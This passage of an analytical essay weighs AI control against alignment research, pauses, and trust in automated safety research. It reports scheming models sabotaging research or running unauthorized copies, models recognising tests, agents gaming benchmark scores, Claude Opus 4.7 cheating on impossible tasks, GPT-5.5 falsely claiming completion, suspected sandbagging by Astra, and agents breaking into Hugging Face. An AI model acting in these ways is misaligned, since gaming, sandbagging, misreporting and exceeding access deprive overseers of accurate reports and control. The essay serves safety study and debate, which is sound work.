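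OpenAI adopted a version of this in its statement of 30 November. It proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, which could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. It also wrote that models had become harder to monitor as they became more capable, so the test for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor them. It added that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

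A leading developer thus accepts that much of what critics of monitoring have argued already applies to existing models. As log-perplexity falls further, Pachocki expects the main methods of checking alignment to keep getting worse and models to keep getting better at recognising tests. The period in which a company can control its AI may therefore be shrinking, as more capable models arrive sooner and monitoring gets harder.

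The proposal needs a milestone that companies cannot simply declare they have reached. Such a milestone is hard to set because a scheming model may behave well in tests. The limit also restrains only those who accept it, so a company that stopped at the threshold while its rival carried on would again have two months.

### The case against slowing down

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he believes people can build it safely, and he thinks its benefits are too great to give up or delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI will soon cure diseases on a large scale, people it could have saved would die during a two-year delay.

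The benefits lost to a delay depend on what it stops. Semafor's *View*, commenting on a plan from the AI Futures Project, argues that existing AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today. A pause on training stronger models need not stop hospitals and laboratories from using current ones, but it would postpone any cure that only a stronger model could find.

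The worry about China is also reasonable, since a long American pause could use up the entire American lead. President Trump rejected the idea in September, saying the US was not going to be "putting on brakes" while it led China. Chinese officials and state media were hostile too. The Global Times described Amodei's appeal as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Some critics suspected the appeal was a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. Commercial motives would be a reason to examine the companies' proposals closely, but they would not change how long the safety research will take.

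Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the harms, partly because governments may regulate badly. They warn against rules that disadvantage cautious companies and countries or concentrate power in a few companies. They would prefer governments to prepare now and set thresholds for dangerous automated research. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest work to making further automation safer. In the calculation, this would raise *k* and lower *m* without stopping either kind of work.

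There is also a case for slowing down later. A year's delay allows two years' worth of human safety research at *k* = 2 and ten years' worth at *k* = 10. If the US can delay for only one year, using that year before AI can help much would seem wasteful. Amodei makes a similar point about calls for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks today's models are capable enough for the extra time to be useful.

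Paul Christiano, a pioneer of alignment research who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argued for slowing AI development now in three lectures in November 2026. Speaking for himself, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and some risk within six to 12 months. He thought the odds of a takeover would be about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He acknowledged that these estimates are subjective and that no quantitative model supports them. He expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research.

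Christiano argues against waiting to slow down, because companies and governments do not yet have the security, governance and risk management to stop when stopping matters most. He thinks they should probably slow down until they do. On this view, much of the benefit of an early delay is that it makes a later one possible. Waiting for a higher *k* makes sense only if people can recognise the right moment and act within weeks, since at *k* = 40 the dangerous model in the example is less than seven weeks away.

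The AI Futures Project's plan, which is on the scale of the illustrative requirement, calls for the US and China to pause frontier research together for a couple of years, with measures to detect cheating. Semafor compares it to a fairy tale in which the world's leaders set aside politics and greed. In September Trump and Xi Jinping did agree to share information about AI's dangers and coordinate on safety, but neither agreed to slow down. Lifland would have the US pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

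## Whether the safety research done in that time can be trusted

Suppose the company gets the delay it needs and its monitoring works throughout. After two years, its AI has produced a method for aligning the next, much stronger model. The researchers study it, run every test they can think of and find nothing wrong. If the method is wrong, the company will build the stronger model with more confidence than it would have had without the research.

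In January 2025 John Wentworth argued that mistakes like this are a much bigger danger than scheming by early AI. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Most of the risk comes from later, much stronger AI, and comparatively little from early transformative AI itself.
2. Early transformative AI therefore helps only if it solves the problem of aligning the stronger AI.
3. Such a solution is hard to verify, because nobody can safely build a superintelligence to try it on.
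4. Work that looks right but is wrong is easier to produce than correct work.
5. So developers may control an early AI perfectly, accept a wrong solution from it, and build the dangerous AI.

The early AI's safety research could be wrong even if the AI isn't scheming. Wentworth calls plausible but wrong work "slop" and compares it to AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks, which show a tiny bird with a fanned-out tail. Real chicks look nothing like that, but someone who has never seen one can't tell, so eventually somebody has to look at a real bird. Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal may only produce more arguments that sound good to the researchers. Establishing that the AI is honest wouldn't help either, because an honest researcher can be wrong.

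Whether the research can be trusted depends heavily on how well reviewers can verify it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one in 100 of the AI's proposed solutions is correct, and that reviewers accept 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, they accept 90 correct and 990 wrong, so only one accepted solution in 12 is correct. For nine in ten accepted solutions to be correct, reviewers could accept only about one in every 1,000 wrong solutions. Monitoring for sabotage would not improve these figures if the wrong solutions are honest mistakes.

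The second step is the easiest to dispute. Early AI could also strengthen computer security, or produce evidence of danger that persuades governments to go slowly. People can check a demonstration that a model misbehaves much more easily than a claim that it never will. But if the stronger AI is eventually built, somebody still has to align it.

### Shlegeris's reply

Buck Shlegeris thought Wentworth had described the main limitations of control reasonably well, but he did not think they justified giving control less than about 20% of all safety research effort. A scheming early model might escape or sabotage research on a large scale, and he thought preventing this was worthwhile in itself.

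Shlegeris also counts getting useful research out of scheming models as part of the control problem. He said researchers had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that was simpler, but they hoped to do more work on getting useful research. He regards getting good research out of a model that isn't scheming as a separate problem, and said control had never been presented as a complete plan.

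This is a good defence of control research, but it leaves Wentworth's main worry for others to address. Control, as Shlegeris defines it, doesn't help if the early AI is honest but its work is wrong. A scheming AI can also produce wrong work, which is probably harder to detect when the AI wants it to pass. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two had identified their disagreement but had not argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming in early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

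Another participant objected that if a method gets good research out of AI, companies would use it at least as eagerly to build superintelligence as to align it, so alignment research would be no closer to finishing first. Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options at that stage, though that doesn't make it wrong. He still thinks it's a good bet to develop ways of getting more use out of AI at the same level of risk.

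Eli Lifland suggested that making a scheming AI work honestly should help safety research more than capability research, because the AI has more to gain from holding back on safety. The objector was not convinced, because a scheming AI might also hold back on capability research for fear of a stronger successor with different goals. Lifland replied that poor work is harder to hide in capability research because it has clearer measures of success.

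The record so far suggests that safety research is hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) observes that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been intertwined with progress in AI as a whole. For example, training models on human feedback made them better behaved and was also essential to the first AI assistants. Shlegeris's bet therefore looks much better if developers also agree to hold back stronger models, as he and other proponents of control have recommended.

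### A calculation with two phases

One commenter put numbers on Wentworth's argument. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe from early AI and *q* the risk from later AI if people survive the first phase. The chance of surviving both is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

The commenter set *p* at 10%, within the 2% to 20% range that Wentworth had called sensible for successful scheming by early AI, and *q* at 99%. The chance of survival is then 0.9%. Spending an extra billion dollars on control halves *p* to 5% and raises survival to 0.95%. Spending a billion on alignment lowers *q* to 98% and raises survival to 1.8%, a gain 18 times as large. The commenter still concluded that both deserved billions, because even a tiny improvement in humanity's chances is worth a great deal.

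If the second risk is 30%, the comparison changes in a way that depends on what the alignment spending achieves. Cutting the risk from 99% to 98% can be understood as removing one percentage point or as roughly doubling the odds of survival. The commenter used the second interpretation to justify the figure.

| Spending | Survival if *q* starts at 99% | Survival if *q* starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
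| None | 0.9% | 63% |
| Control: halve *p* | 0.95% | 66.5% |
| Alignment: cut *q* by one percentage point | 1.8% | 63.9% |
| Alignment: double the odds of surviving the second phase | 1.8% | 74.1% |

If a billion dollars always removes one percentage point of risk, control is now almost four times as good a use of the money as alignment. If it always doubles the odds of surviving a phase, alignment is still the better use, but by a factor of about three. Doubling the odds in a phase that people survive with probability *s* multiplies total survival by 2/(1 + *s*), which is largest when *s* is small, so under this rule the next billion should always go to the more dangerous phase.

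Researchers disagree greatly about how dangerous the second phase is. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. For the new estimate, he assumed that alignment research makes no further progress. His new estimate is hard to reconcile with a second-phase risk anywhere near 99%.

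The example also assumes that control affects only the first phase. If the same money also prevented sabotage of safety research, and this cut the second risk from 99% to 98.9%, the chance of survival would rise to about 1.05%, and nearly two thirds of the gain would come from the second phase. If later AI is as dangerous as Wentworth believes, the main value of control may therefore be that it makes safety research more reliable. Shlegeris said researchers had studied this part of control less.

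### Whether control prevents useful warnings

Jan Kulveit goes further than Wentworth. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (March 2025), he suggests, mostly as a guess, that control could make a catastrophe more likely. If alignment is going well, he argues, control makes little difference. If alignment is failing, most of the AIs that control stops would have failed to seize power anyway, because governments and other institutions are hard to overthrow. But they would have failed publicly, after doing moderate damage, and that might have frightened people into taking the problem seriously.

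Kulveit doubts that an attempt caught inside a company would have the same effect, because companies have strong incentives to play such incidents down. He expects them to say vaguely that the safety systems performed as designed. He compares control to a dam that holds back the floods that come every one, five or ten years, but not the one that comes every 50 years. People feel safe and build houses near the river, so the large flood does more damage than it would have without the dam.

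The main reply is that the most dangerous attempts would not produce a public warning. An AI that sabotages safety research, or runs copies of itself inside the company without permission, has no reason to do anything outsiders would notice. If the company isn't looking for such behaviour, it may never find out. The person making this reply accepts that an escaped AI might cause a visible accident, but thinks a capable one would wait until it had a good chance of winning.

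Kulveit expects AIs to make more mistakes than that, because seeking power invisibly is much harder than seeking it openly. He also expects accidents of every size. His example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that alarmed the public in 2023. He thinks proper control would have kept Sydney out of sight. He also points to aviation, where governments often acted on known dangers only after people had died. The replier doubts that Sydney did much to motivate a response.

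The disagreement turns largely on how often early AI would fail in public. Suppose that early AI causes a catastrophe 10% of the time without control and 5% of the time with it. If people survive that, later AI causes one 50% of the time, or only 30% of the time if a public accident has made people act. Without control, such an accident happens in 40% of the cases that people survive, and their chance of surviving both phases is

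0.9 × (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 52.2%.

If control prevents all these accidents, the chance is 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5%, so control does harm. But if public accidents would have happened in only 10% of cases, the chance without control is 46.8%, and control helps slightly. The chances with and without control are equal if public accidents would have happened in about 14% of cases.

Control works best if people can learn as much from a caught attempt as from an accident. The chance of survival in the first case would then rise to 55.1%, because people would get the warning without the damage. Kulveit's argument therefore supports requiring companies to publish the attempts they catch more than it supports abandoning control.

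Events in 2026 give each side some support. OpenAI halted development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an intrusion it believes its ordinary product safeguards would have prevented. If so, stronger safeguards would also have removed the reason for the halt. But OpenAI also paused some of its work with Astra because of its own tests, and Anthropic delayed a training run without being prompted by an incident. Companies can evidently act before an accident, although both decisions came after the Hugging Face intrusion, which may have made them easier.

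Another objection is that it seems morally wrong to let people walk into a disaster because others may learn from it. Kulveit answers that he is not proposing that anyone deliberately create warnings. The objector had already granted that preventing a smaller disaster can be wrong if it makes extinction more likely, but distrusts plans that rely on predicting other people's mistakes.

### What experiments on present models can check

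Developers have to decide which of an AI's research results to believe. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes judging research by its content from judging it by the process that produced it, including the AI that wrote it. Most evaluation mixes the two. For example, a reader who cannot check every step of a proof may still trust it because a careful mathematician wrote it. When an AI's reliability is in question, developers have to rely much more on checking the content.

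How well people can do that depends on the task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, calls a task *crisp* if it has clear criteria for success and *fuzzy* if it does not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge, and deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future model may well be one of them.

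AI already does well on some crisp tasks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), had Claude agents try to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour, and received a score on several benchmarks. The researchers then tested the methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the top method improved on the untrained model for all ten faults. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

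The researchers also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 people, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because they could keep improving their methods while the people could not, and because their best result was the highest of roughly 150. Starting an agent from a human idea did not improve its results, which is better evidence that the agents needed little guidance on this kind of problem.

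Somebody had already worked out how to measure each of the faults. Another version of the study has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the evidence better. Even for these faults, when the agents had only a single benchmark to improve, their methods did not carry over to other benchmarks.

Methods can also fail on new tasks or a different model. In the earlier study in which Claude agents far outperformed two researchers at using a weak model to train a stronger one, the agents' best method closed 94% of the gap on new mathematical tasks but only 47% on coding. Their second-best method made coding performance worse. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, one of the company's full-scale models. It also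 reports that the agents tried to game the scoring even in this narrow setting, though the researchers caught and disqualified those entries.

The failure on Sonnet 4 did no harm, because Sonnet 4 was safe to experiment on and the researchers could measure the result. They would not have these advantages with a model that could deceive them or do irreversible damage. Wentworth's argument depends most on whether a method that works on models weaker than its inventors also works on a much stronger one. The table shows how far experiments help answer this question for different kinds of research.

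| Research | What people can check now | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a known fault | Scores on benchmarks, including unseen ones | Whether the benchmarks capture the fault in a stronger model |
| Supervising a strong model with a weak one | How much of the gap a method closes when the right answers are known | Whether it works when nobody knows the right answers |
| Control safeguards | How many of the testers' attacks they stop | Whether a stronger model has better attacks |
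| Theorems about training | Whether the proof is valid | Whether its assumptions hold for real models |
| Deciding that the next model is safe | The individual experiments | What all of them together imply |

Capability research has fewer problems of this kind. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* notes that developers can ultimately measure capability by revenue or industrial output, and can usually try again after a failure. The commenter concludes that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on the latter.

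### Combining the evidence

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, people and AI agents together assess whether the next generation of agents is scheming. If the evidence is good enough, the new agents go to work and help assess the generation after them. The plan can fail if the agents sabotage the research or if nobody finds a solution. Bowkis and colleagues set aside both possibilities and ask what happens if the agents are not scheming and the research looks successful.

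In one of their examples, an agent writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor is not scheming. Suppose the company starts out thinking scheming is as likely as not, and each paper alone doubles the odds against it. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to one (2^10), and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

But the papers may all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose that there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and that, if it is, the papers reveal nothing. The chance of scheming is then

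0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%,

a hundred times higher. Writing another hundred papers on the same theory would not bring it below 10%. Every individual paper could be sound, and the company would still go wrong by treating them as separate pieces of evidence.

Human researchers also share assumptions. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues think such errors will be harder to find when AI agents do the research. Agents built from the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, and those mistakes may not resemble human ones. Training that rewards agents for work people approve of also leaves in place the errors people tend to miss. Physicists could keep experimenting until they found their mistake, but a company that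 wrongly judges a superintelligence safe may not get a second attempt.

Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. Testers could catch these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, whereas in open research nobody knows beforehand whether a task is possible.

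### Researchers on handing over the work

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is among the more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he argues that people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. That model could then work out how to align a superintelligence, if people could have done so themselves. People could still read and understand its work, because it would be in their own field.

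Leike's aim avoids part of Wentworth's objection, since the first handover is to a model that people can still test. But that model then has to solve the harder problem, and people have to know when it has succeeded. If the work passes through ten generations of AI, and each handover independently has a 95% chance of going right, the chance that they all go right is about 60%.

Leike reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite concentrating on them for much of the year. He thinks automated research could succeed anyway, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas and spend very little of their time on decisions that need good taste. But the time these decisions take is a poor measure of their importance, because a researcher may choose the wrong question in an afternoon and waste a year on it.

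A reader of the essay objected that these judgments are made throughout a project, from how to structure the code to which results to plot, so nobody could check them separately. One answer was that most of them probably don't matter much, and that people will go on evaluating the important results for some time. That is reassuring as long as people can identify and understand the important results.

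Pachocki also plans to use automated alignment research, but he is less confident about how people will check it. He writes that no satisfactory theory explains how models apply what they have learned to new situations, and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. For now, he thinks being able to test alignment methods is arguably more important than the methods themselves.

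One of his colleagues at OpenAI, an early developer of Lean, argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models increasingly know when people are watching them, so future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave if nobody could stop them. The colleague also fears that models may soon bias their advice on alignment, because they have preferences about how people will train later models. Transformer reports that another OpenAI researcher, Marcus Williams, is very worried that Astra already underperforms on safety tasks it dislikes.

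If these fears are right, waiting for better test results will not settle whether developers can trust the research. The argument is weaker against research on small models, which are probably worse at working out their situation. But results from small models matter only if they carry over to large models, which people can no longer test reliably.

There is no agreed standard for deciding when an AI is ready to do safety research. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) reports that the alignment researchers it asked had no benchmark or checklist for this. Seth Herd, a researcher at the Astera Institute, told the magazine that models are better at saying things that sound right than things that are right. Ryan Greenblatt expects developers will have to rely on AI anyway if progress speeds up, because "you don't have better options".

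A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* thinks the paper exaggerates the danger of false confidence. When people delegate work to someone they trust less than themselves, they usually give the results less weight. A company could do the same with its AI's research, and in the example of the ten papers it might refuse to believe that the risk was below 10%. It would then know that it had no method good enough to rely on. That is far safer than trusting a wrong one, provided the company is willing to wait to build the stronger model while it looks for better evidence.
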